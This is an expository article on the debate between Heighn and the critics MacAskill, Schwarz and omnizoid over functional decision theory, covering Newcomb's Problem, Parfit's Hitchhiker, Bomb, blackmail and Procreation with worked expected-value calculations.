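# Heighn's defense of functional decision theory against MacAskill and Schwarz

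## Functional decision theory and the dispute over it

Decision theory studies which choice is rational for an agent with given beliefs and goals. Most theories in the field tell the agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility. To calculate this, the agent assigns a number to how good each possible outcome would be, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. The theories disagree about which probabilities to use. The two standard answers are causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, set out a third, functional decision theory (FDT). Two academic philosophers, Wolfgang Schwarz and William MacAskill, published sharp criticisms of FDT. Heighn, a user of the online forum LessWrong, answered both in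 a series of posts between 2021 and 2025.

### Newcomb's Problem

The dispute starts from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) gives the version that Heighn later quotes. An agent stands in front of a transparent box, A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box, B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past predictions were right 99% of the time has put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind. She has made her prediction and left. The agent can take only B ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing").

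Suppose many people face this choice, and the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. One-boxers find the million 99 times in 100, so they average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxers usually find B empty and leave with $1,000, but once in 100 times the predictor is wrong and they collect $1,001,000. They average 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so one-boxers get ninety times as much. With these prizes, one-boxers come out ahead on average as long as the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

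But by the time of the choice, the money is already in B or it isn't. Taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if B is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if B is empty, so two-boxing adds exactly $1,000 whatever the predictor did. Both calculations are correct, and the dispute is over which should guide the choice.

### Three theories, one formula

Under CDT, the agent should pick the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected utility. Her choice can't change what is in box B, so she assigns the same probability to B being full whether she takes one box or both. Two-boxing therefore has an expected payoff $1,000 higher. A competent predictor anticipates this and leaves B empty, so the CDT agent typically gets $1,000.

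Under EDT, she should pick the act with the highest expected utility when the act is taken as evidence. Learning that she is about to one-box would be excellent news, because it would make it 99% likely that the million is there. Learning that she is about to two-box would be bad news, so she one-boxes.

FDT evaluates the possible outputs of an agent's decision procedure rather than her individual acts. She should pick the output that would have the best results wherever that procedure is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares use "decision procedure" to mean the rules and methods that turn her beliefs and goals into a choice. They assume that a reliable predictor works from an accurate model of that procedure, so the same reasoning runs twice, first in the predictor's model and later in the agent. Box B is almost certainly full if that reasoning comes out as "one box" and almost certainly empty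 if it comes out as "two boxes", so the FDT agent one-boxes too.

FDT and EDT give different answers in the Smoking Lesion, a problem set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. A lesion gives people both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal lung cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent abstains, since smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. A CDT agent smokes, since abstaining can't remove it. An FDT agent also smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning and her risk of cancer is therefore the same whatever decision her reasoning produces. Yudkowsky and Soares present one-boxing in Newcomb's problem and smoking here as the combination that earns the most, and neither standard CDT nor standard EDT recommends both.

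MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, sorts the theories by the correlations they count. Under CDT, only what the agent causes matters. Under EDT, every correlation with her act matters. Under FDT, some non-causal correlations matter, namely those with events that would be different if her algorithm had a different output. His notation makes the comparison exact. Let A be an act, S a state of the world (here, "B is full" or "B is empty") and U(A, S) the utility of doing A in that state. The expected utility of A is then the sum, over all the states, of the probability of S given A times U(A, S). The theories differ only in what "given A" means:

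- EDT uses P(S ∣ A), the ordinary conditional probability of S once the agent learns that she does A.
- CDT uses P(S ∖ A), which reflects her judgment of what she can causally bring about. On the usual reading it is the probability that S would come about if she were to choose A.
- FDT uses P(S † A), the probability that S would obtain if the algorithm she is running in this situation had A as its output.

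In Newcomb's Problem the three versions give these results, where *q* is whatever chance the CDT agent assigns to B being full:

| Theory | Chance that B is full, one-boxing / two-boxing | Expected payoff of one-boxing | Expected payoff of two-boxing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EDT | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| CDT | *q* / *q* | *q* × $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| FDT | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

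The dagger is MacAskill's own notation. He cautions that, strictly speaking, FDT ranks the outputs of algorithms rather than acts, and he doesn't concede that anyone has made clear what P(S † A) means. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, reads the supposition more broadly than MacAskill. On his reading, the agent asks what would happen if FDT itself recommended A, in which case every FDT agent in history who faced the same problem would have done A. One of his counterexamples, Procreation, depends on this reading.

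### Subjunctive dependence

FDT depends on a link between the agent's choice and the predictor's earlier prediction, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain with calculators. If someone enters 6288 + 1048 into two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe and one shows 7336, you can be fairly sure that the other does too, even if their designs differ and neither influences the other. They agree because they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both "subjunctively depends" on that function.

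Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish subjunctive dependence from causal dependence, which they treat as a special case of it, and from mere correlation. A scribe in Paris who writes down whatever a calculator shows depends on it both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else. But if the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo are both pink, neither color depends on the other, because the Tokyo calculator would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the objection that the agreement between calculators might be causal, through some shared history. They reply that humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe could each discover arithmetic independently, and their calculators would still agree.

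The clearest example involving a decision is a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin in another room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the twin does, and her twin does the same. An FDT agent cooperates because she reasons that her twin is thinking the same way and will reach the same decision. In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor's model of the agent effectively takes the place of the twin. The model can be wrong, just as a calculator can malfunction, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that such errors weaken the dependence between the prediction and the agent's decision without removing it.

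In *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, Heighn (2025) uses the same picture to explain why the predictor is so reliable. Knowing that a calculator adds helps a great deal in predicting what it will show for 34 + 42, and Heighn thinks such knowledge may even be necessary. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people don't involve this kind of knowledge.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is that it requires agents to reason from logically impossible suppositions. If a function outputs "two boxes" for a certain input, it does so as a matter of logic, just as 6288 + 1048 equals 7336. An agent whose procedure in fact outputs "two boxes" therefore has to suppose something logically impossible to weigh one-boxing, and philosophers have no satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions. Yudkowsky and Soares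 regard this as a technical difficulty, on the grounds that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved claims that may turn out to be contradictions. Schwarz and MacAskill both think the problem is more fundamental.

### Parfit's Hitchhiker

In Newcomb's Problem the agent can't see into box B. Heighn also relies heavily on a case without that uncertainty, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers her a ride into the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Once she is in the city, should she pay?

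A CDT agent doesn't pay, because paying can no longer cause her rescue. An EDT agent doesn't pay either, because she already knows she is in the city, so paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. If these agents can foresee how they will reason on arrival, neither can honestly promise the money, and the driver almost always leaves them behind. For an FDT agent, the question "do I pay once I'm in the city?" has one answer, which determines both what the driver detects in the desert and what she does at the cash machine, so she pays. If rescue is worth $1,000,000, agents who would pay average 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and agents who wouldn't pay average 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

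Many people share the intuition that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a version of Newcomb's Problem with two transparent boxes has the same structure. The predictor fills B if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full, yet the common view is that a rational agent takes both. They attribute the difference to framing, since a death in the desert is vivid and so is a visible pile of money, and they recommend one-boxing in the transparent case as well. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* (Heighn, 2022) uses the hitchhiker as the model for answering Bomb, MacAskill's best-known counterexample, in which an FDT agent takes a box she has been told holds a live bomb.

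### How the dispute unfolded

Yudkowsky and Soares released their paper in October 2017 and revised it in May 2018. Schwarz refereed it for a philosophy journal and recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the paper had already gone through one round, and the editors rejected it. Schwarz doesn't normally publish his referee reports, but he posted this one on his blog in 2018, partly to explain why the theory struggled to gain acceptance among academic philosophers and partly to explain why he thought it was wrong. FDT later appeared in a leading journal, when *The Journal of Philosophy* published Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020).

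MacAskill published his critique on LessWrong in September 2019. He wrote it as a quick note, at the suggestion of the researcher Carl Shulman, because academic decision theorists had said little in public about functional decision theory, which many people in the rationalist community around LessWrong took seriously. He apologized that it was sloppier than a philosophy paper.

Heighn, a newcomer to the field, joined the dispute two years later. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, posted on 12 November 2021, went through MacAskill's objections one by one. It drew 221 comments, while none of Heighn's other LessWrong posts has drawn more than 19. Heighn posted *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* on 5 January 2022 and *Defending Functional Decision Theory* on 8 February. The last post responded to both critics again, with a firmer grasp of the theory.

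Heighn next debated omnizoid, a blogger who also writes as Bentham's Bulldog and who had used FDT as a prime example in an article arguing that Yudkowsky is often confidently wrong. After omnizoid invited people to debate the theory, Heighn opened with *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1* on 4 September 2023, and the two traded posts for two weeks. Heighn returned to the subject on 21 August 2025 in the post on Newcomblike problems, which relies on the idea that an agent can't tell whether she is the real one or the predictor's simulation. In June 2026 Bentham's Bulldog attacked the theory again in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* and reported that hardly any academic decision theorists accept it.

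### The two positions

The critics judge an act by what it achieves in the situation the agent is actually in. omnizoid (2023), in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, describes rationality as a matter of "what it is wise to do in a particular situation". MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness, which says which acts are right, from a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing. CDT and EDT are criteria of rightness. Which procedure would serve an agent best is a separate question that depends on her world. She may be better off with a disposition to cooperate or keep promises, but an act that flows from that disposition can still be irrational. MacAskill holds that when she knows the state of the world and every payoff, she should take the highest payoff, a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Schwarz argues similarly that someone who already faces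 a blackmailer can no longer choose not to be blackmailed. He allows that selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following FDT, but he isn't persuaded that this makes its advice correct. He adds that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

Heighn judges a decision procedure by its expected utility and holds that the right act is whatever the best procedure outputs. On this view, nobody can be the kind of person who one-boxes and then take both boxes. As Heighn puts it, "one-boxers one-box, and those who one-box are one-boxers". Heighn argues that the agent's decision happens in the predictor's model before it happens in the agent, so the contents of the boxes depend on the decision and should not be held fixed when asking which choice is best. Heighn accepts that the resulting advice can look strange in rare cases but considers it correct there too. The standard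 is how well a procedure does across all fair problems, roughly those in which the outcome depends on how the agent behaves and not on which theory she holds. Heighn's interest is also partly practical. The reaction to Schwarz gives the aim as finding the right theory to build into an artificial superintelligence, for which the relevant measure is something like total utility over a lifetime.

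## Bomb: whether to take the box with the bomb in it

In Bomb, an agent faces two open boxes, Left and Right, and must take one. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to see which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left, and otherwise she left it empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions. She also left a note saying that she predicted Right and therefore put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe. She will never meet anyone again or face another choice that someone has predicted, so she can't gain a reputation or a later reward by sticking to a policy that harms her now.

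CDT and EDT both recommend Right. The agent can see the bomb, so taking Left would neither remove it nor be evidence that it isn't there. FDT recommends Left. If the agent's procedure outputs "Left", it also output "Left" in the predictor's simulation, so the box is almost certainly empty and she keeps her $100. FDT reasons this way even though she sees the bomb. MacAskill quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as accepting that an FDT agent may have to imagine "worlds in which her observations were different".

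MacAskill's objection rests on Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who knows the state of the world and every payoff should choose the option with the highest payoff. In Bomb, the agent knows that Left means death and Right means losing $100, so FDT violates the principle by recommending Left. Some would object that a careful reasoner is never certain of anything empirical. MacAskill replies that people are certain of whatever belongs to their evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same objection to FDT.

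### The two sums

Heighn values the agent's life at $1,000,000. Before the prediction, someone who is going to take Left has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of dying, which amounts to an expected loss of $10⁻¹⁸. Someone who is going to take Right loses $100. Left is better unless the agent values her life at more than $10²⁶. If her life is worth $1,000,000, Left has the lower expected loss with any predictor that errs less than once in 10,000 predictions.

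The calculation assumes that the predictor is as reliable with Left-takers as with Right-takers. If nearly everyone takes Right, she could have an excellent record by always predicting Right, and taking Left would then be fatal every time.

Once the agent has seen the bomb, Left costs her $1,000,000 and Right costs her $100. As in Newcomb's Problem, the two sides disagree about which sum should guide her.

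### Heighn's three replies

Heighn first replied, in 2021, that all but one in a trillion trillion agents who take Left find the box empty. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn added that Guaranteed Payoffs should apply the first time the agent makes the decision, which is in the predictor's head. At that point, taking Left virtually guarantees that she lives and pays nothing. But this changes the principle, because MacAskill's version is for an agent who already knows the state of the world, and in the predictor's head that state is still open. Bentham's Bulldog responds that the rarity of the case doesn't matter, because an agent who is in it still needs good advice.

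In 2022 Heighn compared taking Left with paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker. Objecting that the bomb is already in Left is like objecting that the hitchhiker is already in the city. Both agents know what was predicted, and both could gain by ignoring their policy, since the hitchhiker would keep her money and the agent in Bomb would save her life. But agents who would ignore their policy at that point get left in the desert or find a bomb in Left. Heighn concludes that in Bomb, too, the agent shouldn't treat the prediction as fixed.

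The two cases do share this structure, but a hitchhiker who pays is in the situation that payers normally face, and her payment confirms the driver's prediction. An agent who takes Left when there is a bomb in it is in a situation that Left-takers almost never face, because the predictor was wrong about her. She suffers all the harm of her policy and gets none of its benefit. The comparison also doesn't work against MacAskill, because he counts Parfit's Hitchhiker among the cases where a good disposition produces an irrational act.

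Heighn's third reply, in *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, disputes MacAskill's remark that the agent takes Left "in the full knowledge" that she will burn. Heighn argues that the simulated agent sees the same things as the real one, so an agent who sees a bomb can't tell which she is. If she is the simulation, taking Left kills nobody and leads the predictor to leave the box empty.

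Heighn illustrates this with an example called Identical Rooms. Omega, a very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin and puts the agent to sleep in one of two identical white rooms, depending on the result. She wakes with no memory of this and may take or leave a box, which contains $10,000 if the coin came up heads and a $100 fine if tails. Taking it has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, so she should take it. Heighn then asks whether she should take it if the coin came up tails, and dismisses the question because the agent can't know that it did.

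The example is modeled on an older puzzle, Counterfactual Mugging. Omega tells the agent that a fair coin came up tails and asks her for $100. If it had come up heads, he would have given her $10,000, provided he predicted that she would pay after tails. As in the example, agents who pay gain $4,950 on average. Heighn argues that the two problems are equivalent if Omega predicts by simulation, because an agent who hears that the coin came up tails may be a simulation that Omega is running after the real coin came up heads.

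The odds matter more in Bomb. Suppose the agent cares about what happens to the real person, even if she herself is the simulation, and thinks it 50% likely that she is. Compared with Right, Left saves $100 if she is the simulation and costs an extra $999,900 if she is real, an expected loss of $499,900. Left is better only if she is more than 99.99% sure that she is the simulation. Her uncertainty about who she is favors whichever choice she already expects to make. A firm Left-taker can be sure enough for Left to be better, because real Left-takers almost never see a bomb. A firm Right-taker sees the bomb once in the simulation and once in reality, so her odds are even and Right is better.

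Heighn's case for Left also depends on the claim that the decision-maker is both agents, at different times, and makes one decision for both. This is the idea of subjunctive dependence again, so a critic who rejects it has no new reason to take Left.

A commenter under Heighn's post tested the reply by supposing that the predictor works out the agent's choice by studying her brain, without simulating her. FDT still seems to recommend Left, because the prediction still depends on her decision procedure, but she no longer has any particular reason to think she might be a simulation. Another commenter answered that FDT doesn't require agents to reason about simulations at all. If that is right, the argument for Left still holds, but Heighn can no longer deny that she knows what Left will do to her. A commenter under MacAskill's critique suggested avoiding this problem by holding that any sufficiently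 accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious. That is a substantial claim about minds, and nothing in FDT supports it.

One of Bentham's Bulldog's two objections to the reply stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious. The agent knows that she is conscious, so she knows that she is real. A faithful simulation would still go through the same steps, including "I am conscious, so I am real", and reach the same choice. The dependence between their choices therefore remains, but the real agent now knows that taking Left will kill her.

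Decision theorists usually assume a self-interested agent, and a self-interested simulation wouldn't care whether someone else later saves $100. A commenter under MacAskill's critique had drawn the same conclusion. A simulated agent of this kind has nothing at stake, since the simulation ends when she chooses, but a real one would burn, so the agent should take Right.

### What the simulated agent sees

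MacAskill doesn't specify what the simulated agent sees, and FDT's advice depends on it. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes it, and the predictor puts no bomb there. A real agent who finds a bomb then knows that something has gone wrong. Since nobody predicted what she would do on seeing a bomb, FDT recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do. The counterexample works only if the simulated agent sees the bomb too.

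The note creates another difficulty. Suppose the predictor always leaves a note and always reports her prediction truthfully. An agent can then follow one of four policies:

| The agent's policy | Prediction that comes true | What it costs her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take Left | Left | Nothing |
| Always take Right | Right | $100 |
| Take Right if there is a bomb, Left if there isn't | Either | $100 or nothing, depending on which the predictor picks |
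| Do the opposite of what the predictor wrote | Neither | $100 or her life |

The predictor is wrong whenever an agent does the opposite of what a truthful note says she predicted. According to a commenter under Heighn's 2025 post, if she leaves a note with probability *p*, and it is true with probability *t*, she is wrong about an agent who always does this at least *p* × *t* of the time. To keep her error rate below 10⁻²⁴, she must almost never leave a truthful note. In the commenter's model, where the chance of a note doesn't depend on the prediction, the best policy is to take Left when there is no note and Right when a note reports a bomb, so FDT would give the advice that MacAskill wants.

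Few people would do the opposite of every note, so the predictor might still have an excellent record in practice. The third policy in the table, avoiding bombs, matters more. An agent who follows it pays nothing if the predictor chooses to predict Left, and in that case being willing to take the bomb gains her nothing.

*Pragmatic FDT, and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a repaired version of the problem. The predictor works out how the agent would respond to a note and a bomb. If she would take Right, the predictor leaves both, and if she would take Left, the predictor leaves neither. Avoiding the bomb now reliably costs $100. The post compares this predictor to a ransomware gang that attacks only companies it expects to pay. A company that refuses on principle is almost always safe, but it loses its data if the gang misjudges it. The post accepts that loss because the policy works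 well everywhere else, and argues that critics are judging the single branch while defenders are judging the whole policy.

Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, rewrote the case as Bomb\*. Both boxes are transparent, with no note and no mention of a simulation. Omega predicted what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left, and put one there only if he expected her to take Right. His error rate of one in a trillion trillion applies to exactly this situation. Right contains a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. This replaces the original $100 cost of taking Right, since the last person in the universe would have little use for money. FDT clearly recommends Left here, so Bomb\* gives the critics the counterexample that MacAskill intended.

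### Demski's reply

Abram Demski, a decision theory researcher who commented on a draft of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objected to the way MacAskill poses the problem. Demski holds that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it, which he calls its "construction". The construction implies a probability for each way things could have gone, and a policy should be judged by its average result under those probabilities. In Bomb, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that a Left-taker does better than a Right-taker. Demski compares the agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who loses a bet at such odds and then complains that the bet was irrational. If there were no predictor, and Left contained a bomb while Right cost $100, FDT would also recommend Right.

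MacAskill doubts that a choice should be judged by the agent's earlier probabilities. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. By her earlier expectations, he argues, she should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski answers that a policy can take new information into account. Even by her earlier expectations, the best policy is to eat whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. Choosing a policy in advance usually leads to the same choice as deciding on current information. The choices can differ in cases like Bomb, where someone has predicted how the agent will respond to what she sees.

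This deals with the sandwiches, but the gambling comparison is less exact. A gambler who has lost can't undo the loss, whereas the agent in front of the bomb can still save her life for $100. She is more like a gambler who has lost but can still leave without paying. Whether she should depends on whether a policy that was worth adopting makes each act under it rational.

### Whether a good disposition can produce an irrational act

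MacAskill thinks the best decision procedure needn't match the criterion of rightness. In chess, the criterion of success is checkmate, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will do worse than one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. He reads FDT as a theory on which an act is right if it conforms to the best decision procedure, much as rule-consequentialists judge acts by whether they follow the best set of rules. On this reading, FDT is "not playing the same game" as CDT and EDT.

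MacAskill thinks the best procedure also depends on what the person judging it knows. Suppose a long-dead predictor has filled some boxes for MacAskill's child. He would hope that she followed EDT or FDT if he didn't know what was in the boxes, but CDT if he knew and she didn't.

MacAskill's own proposal, Global CDT, applies CDT's standard to anything one can evaluate, including acts, characters, rules and dispositions. Under Global CDT, it would be best in Bomb to become a Left-taker before the prediction but to take Right once the bomb is there. Demski replies that one can also evaluate an algorithm's output in a given situation, and that by MacAskill's standard the best output in Bomb is "Left". Outputting "Left" would then be right under Global CDT and taking Left would be wrong, although the agent in front of the boxes can't output "Left" without taking Left.

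Heighn's 2023 debate with omnizoid centered on the same disagreement. omnizoid imagined a being that creates people only if it predicts that they will later cut off their own legs for no benefit. In Heighn's more precise version, people would rather live without legs than not exist. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid grants that leg-cutters do better on average but calls the act irrational, because someone who already exists has nothing to gain from it.

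In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn (2023) accepted that FDT agents would cut off their legs, but denied that the best type of agent to be can differ from the type that acts wisely. Heighn treats asking what type of agent to be as equivalent to asking what to decide, because an agent one-boxes if and only if it is a one-boxer, and the same holds for any other act.

omnizoid (2023), in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, objected that Heighn assumes this equivalence without arguing for it, and gave four cases where being rational doesn't pay. In one, a demon gives a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. In another, gangs beat up followers of FDT, and in a third, a demon tortures anyone who is very rational. Heighn can set these aside as unfair, because the agent's choices make no difference to how she is treated. The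 remaining case is harder to dismiss. By sheer luck, the being creates someone who won't cut off her legs, and she does better than the leg-cutters because of what she chooses. Heighn can reply only that such luck is too rare to make hers the better policy, which is also the 2021 reply to Bomb.

Heighn's argument shows that an agent can't be a thorough Left-taker and then take Right. The critics can accept this, since they already hold that a useful disposition sometimes produces an irrational act. They reject the step from "it is best to be a Left-taker" to "it is wise to take Left". Heighn supports that step by claiming that the decision also takes place in the predictor's head, and omnizoid answers that people make decisions only after they exist. One commenter suggested replacing "rational" with "useful". With that change, the most useful act in a situation can differ from the act the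 most useful algorithm would choose, and the two sides are answering different questions.

### FDT as a theory of commitment

In July 2026, Schmied proposed accepting this division and no longer presenting FDT as a theory of rational choice. Both sides agree that it can be useful to bind oneself in advance, for example to refuse a blackmailer. Schmied suggests a single "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to beforehand. Someone who makes it will act as FDT recommends, without having to believe that her choice changes the past or that burning to death is rational.

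In Bomb\*, she asks what her earlier self would have committed to. Her earlier self would have accepted one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death by taking Left to avoid the hours of cleaning that came with taking Right. She therefore takes Left and dies out of loyalty to that decision. Schmied admits that this is still counterintuitive and considers it an empirical question whether a human could go through with it.

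Schmied prefers this view to Global CDT partly because it replaces many separate evaluations with one principle, and partly because it covers situations the agent never anticipated. Suppose that in Counterfactual Mugging the coin could only have landed tails, though the agent didn't know this. The $10,000 was then never a real possibility, and Schmied argues that judging her dispositions by what she knows after learning the result gives her no reason to pay. The great commitment does give her a reason, because she would have agreed to pay while she was still uncertain.

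The case for making the commitment is weaker once the prediction has been made, because a commitment can cause a predictor to expect Left only if the agent makes it before the predictor studies her. Schmied replies that hardly anyone needs to worry about this, because nobody has been predicting people accurately enough for it to matter. That is plausible in real life, but it doesn't help an agent in Bomb\* who commits only after Omega has filled the boxes.

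A commenter on the LessWrong version of the post, whom Schmied addresses as Wei, objected to giving up the word "rational" so early. The commenter thinks there may still be an account on which people should always do what is rational, and sees finding one as a core goal of this kind of decision theory. Schmied largely agrees and offers the commitment reading mainly to help the two sides talk to each other. Schmied thinks anyone who tries to justify taking Left as the correct choice will eventually have to answer metaphysical questions, such as whether alternate realities exist.

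## Schwarz's cases and whether FDT agents do better

Bomb depends on an extremely rare mistake by the predictor. Schwarz uses less extreme cases to argue against the claim Heighn relies on most, that people who follow FDT do better than people who don't. He starts with three cases in which, on the usual view among decision theorists, being irrational is an advantage.

In Blackmail, Donald has committed an indiscretion and Stormy has found out. Refusing to pay her would hurt him more than paying, so she blackmails him if she expects him to act rationally and leaves him alone if she expects him to refuse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a Twin, Twinky and her clone each get 5 years in prison if both confess and 1 year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets 10 years. Neither cares what happens to the other. Newcomb's Problem with transparent boxes is like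 the original, except that the participant can see whether the million is there.

| Case | Schwarz and CDT | EDT | Heighn and FDT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse, if the blackmailer is reliable enough |
| Twin | Confess | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Transparent boxes | Take both | Take both | Take one |

Schwarz originally called FDT's advice "insane" in all three cases. In a comment under Heighn's January 2022 reaction, he withdrew the word for the Twin case only. He called that case tricky but still thought Twinky should confess.

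Twinky doesn't know what her clone has done, so EDT agrees with FDT here, unlike in the other two cases. The argument for silence also works with an imperfect clone. If *r* is the chance that the clone does what Twinky does, she serves an average of *r* × 1 + (1 − *r*) × 10 = 10 − 9*r* years if she stays silent and 5*r* years if she confesses. Silence is better whenever *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%. A CDT agent ignores these averages and confesses, because confessing shortens her sentence by one year if the clone stays silent and by five years if the clone confesses.

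### A fallible blackmailer

To show how odd refusal looks, Schwarz supposes that the victim must make a single payment of $1 or be ruined. She is certain that she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Heighn first replied that this is irrelevant, since Stormy would foresee that an FDT agent won't pay and so would never blackmail one. Schwarz answered that his blackmailer is very reliable but not infallible, so an FDT agent can still be blackmailed, and she then does worse than a CDT agent.

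Heighn responded by calculating the expected value of refusing and of paying. Paying has a value of −1, refusing and being exposed −9, and not being blackmailed 0. Let *p* be the blackmailer's accuracy. She has a 1 − *p* chance of blackmailing someone who would refuse, so a refuser's expected value is (1 − *p*) × (−9) = 9*p* − 9. She has a *p* chance of blackmailing someone who would pay, so a payer's expected value is −*p*. These are equal at *p* = 0.9, so FDT recommends refusing above that accuracy and paying below it.

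Refusing is better only when *p* exceeds *L*/(*L* + *c*), where *L* is the loss from exposure and *c* is the payment. Schwarz's victim pays $1 to avoid ruin. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, the blackmailer must be more than 99.9999% accurate for FDT to recommend refusing. In October 2022, a commenter whom Schwarz addresses as James made the same point without the numbers and accused Schwarz of a major mistake. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying some fallible blackmailers, but pointed out that his counterexample still works if the blackmailer is reliable enough.

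In 2023 omnizoid described such a blackmailer, with one chance in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) of blackmailing someone who wouldn't give in. In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn accepts that an FDT agent would refuse to pay him, assuming he picks his victims by predicting how they will respond. If he blackmails everyone, and people who refuse happen to be that rare, an FDT agent pays. So FDT's advice is less rigid than Schwarz's first description suggests. But none of these calculations helps an agent who refuses to pay and is blackmailed anyway because a reliable blackmailer misjudged her. She loses 9 when she could have lost 1, and Heighn's answer, as in Bomb, is that such cases are rare.

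### Money in plain view

Schwarz's demon predicts whether a participant will take one box or two. After a comment from Vladimir Nesov, Heighn acknowledged answering the version in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper instead. In that version, the prediction is about what the agent does on seeing both boxes full.

Schwarz says that an FDT agent who sees an empty right-hand box does worse than a CDT agent because she leaves the $1,000 as well. But in Yudkowsky and Soares's version, nobody has predicted what she does on seeing an empty box, so an FDT agent takes the $1,000. With a 99% accurate predictor, FDT agents average 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, while agents who always take both boxes average $11,000. Schwarz can still object that an FDT agent who sees two full boxes gives up $1,000.

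A commenter on Schwarz's blog suspected that this looks sensible because the prize is large, and suggested a case with smaller sums, which Schwarz then spelled out. Alice gives Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday. She convinces him that before paying him she had worked out what he should do on Friday according to FDT, and that she would have given him only $10 if the answer had been to keep the money. If Fred is an FDT agent, he returns the $9 because $11 is more than $10, even though he already has the $20 and Alice has no way to take any of it. Anyone who leaves the $1,000 behind for Heighn's reason should also pay Alice.

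### Procreation

In Schwarz's fourth case, an agent is deciding whether to have children. She knows they would make her life miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not exist. She also has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, he would probably have done so, and she would not exist. FDT therefore recommends that she have children. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and has a much better life.

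Heighn objects that the two agents face different problems. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* values a childless life at $1,000,000 and a life with children at $100,000, and assumes a 99% chance that an FDT agent's father made the same choice she does. The FDT agent expects 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 from having children and 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 from staying childless. The CDT agent's father had children whatever she decides, so she chooses between $100,000 and $1,000,000. Heighn puts her advantage over the FDT agent at $990,000, but the correct figure is $1,000,000 − $99,000 = $901,000. The error doesn't affect the objection, which is that staying childless means the FDT agent was probably never born but has no such consequence for the CDT agent. Heighn likens the comparison to criticizing CDT because EDT earns more in Newcomb's Problem than CDT earns in Parfit's Hitchhiker.

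Heighn also describes a mirror image in which the father followed CDT, to show how easily one can rig such a case. Heighn says that FDT agents in this version stay childless and live happily, while CDT agents never exist. This doesn't work, because a father who follows CDT stays childless whatever theory his daughter would have held. A daughter of either kind therefore probably never exists, and if one does, she lives happily.

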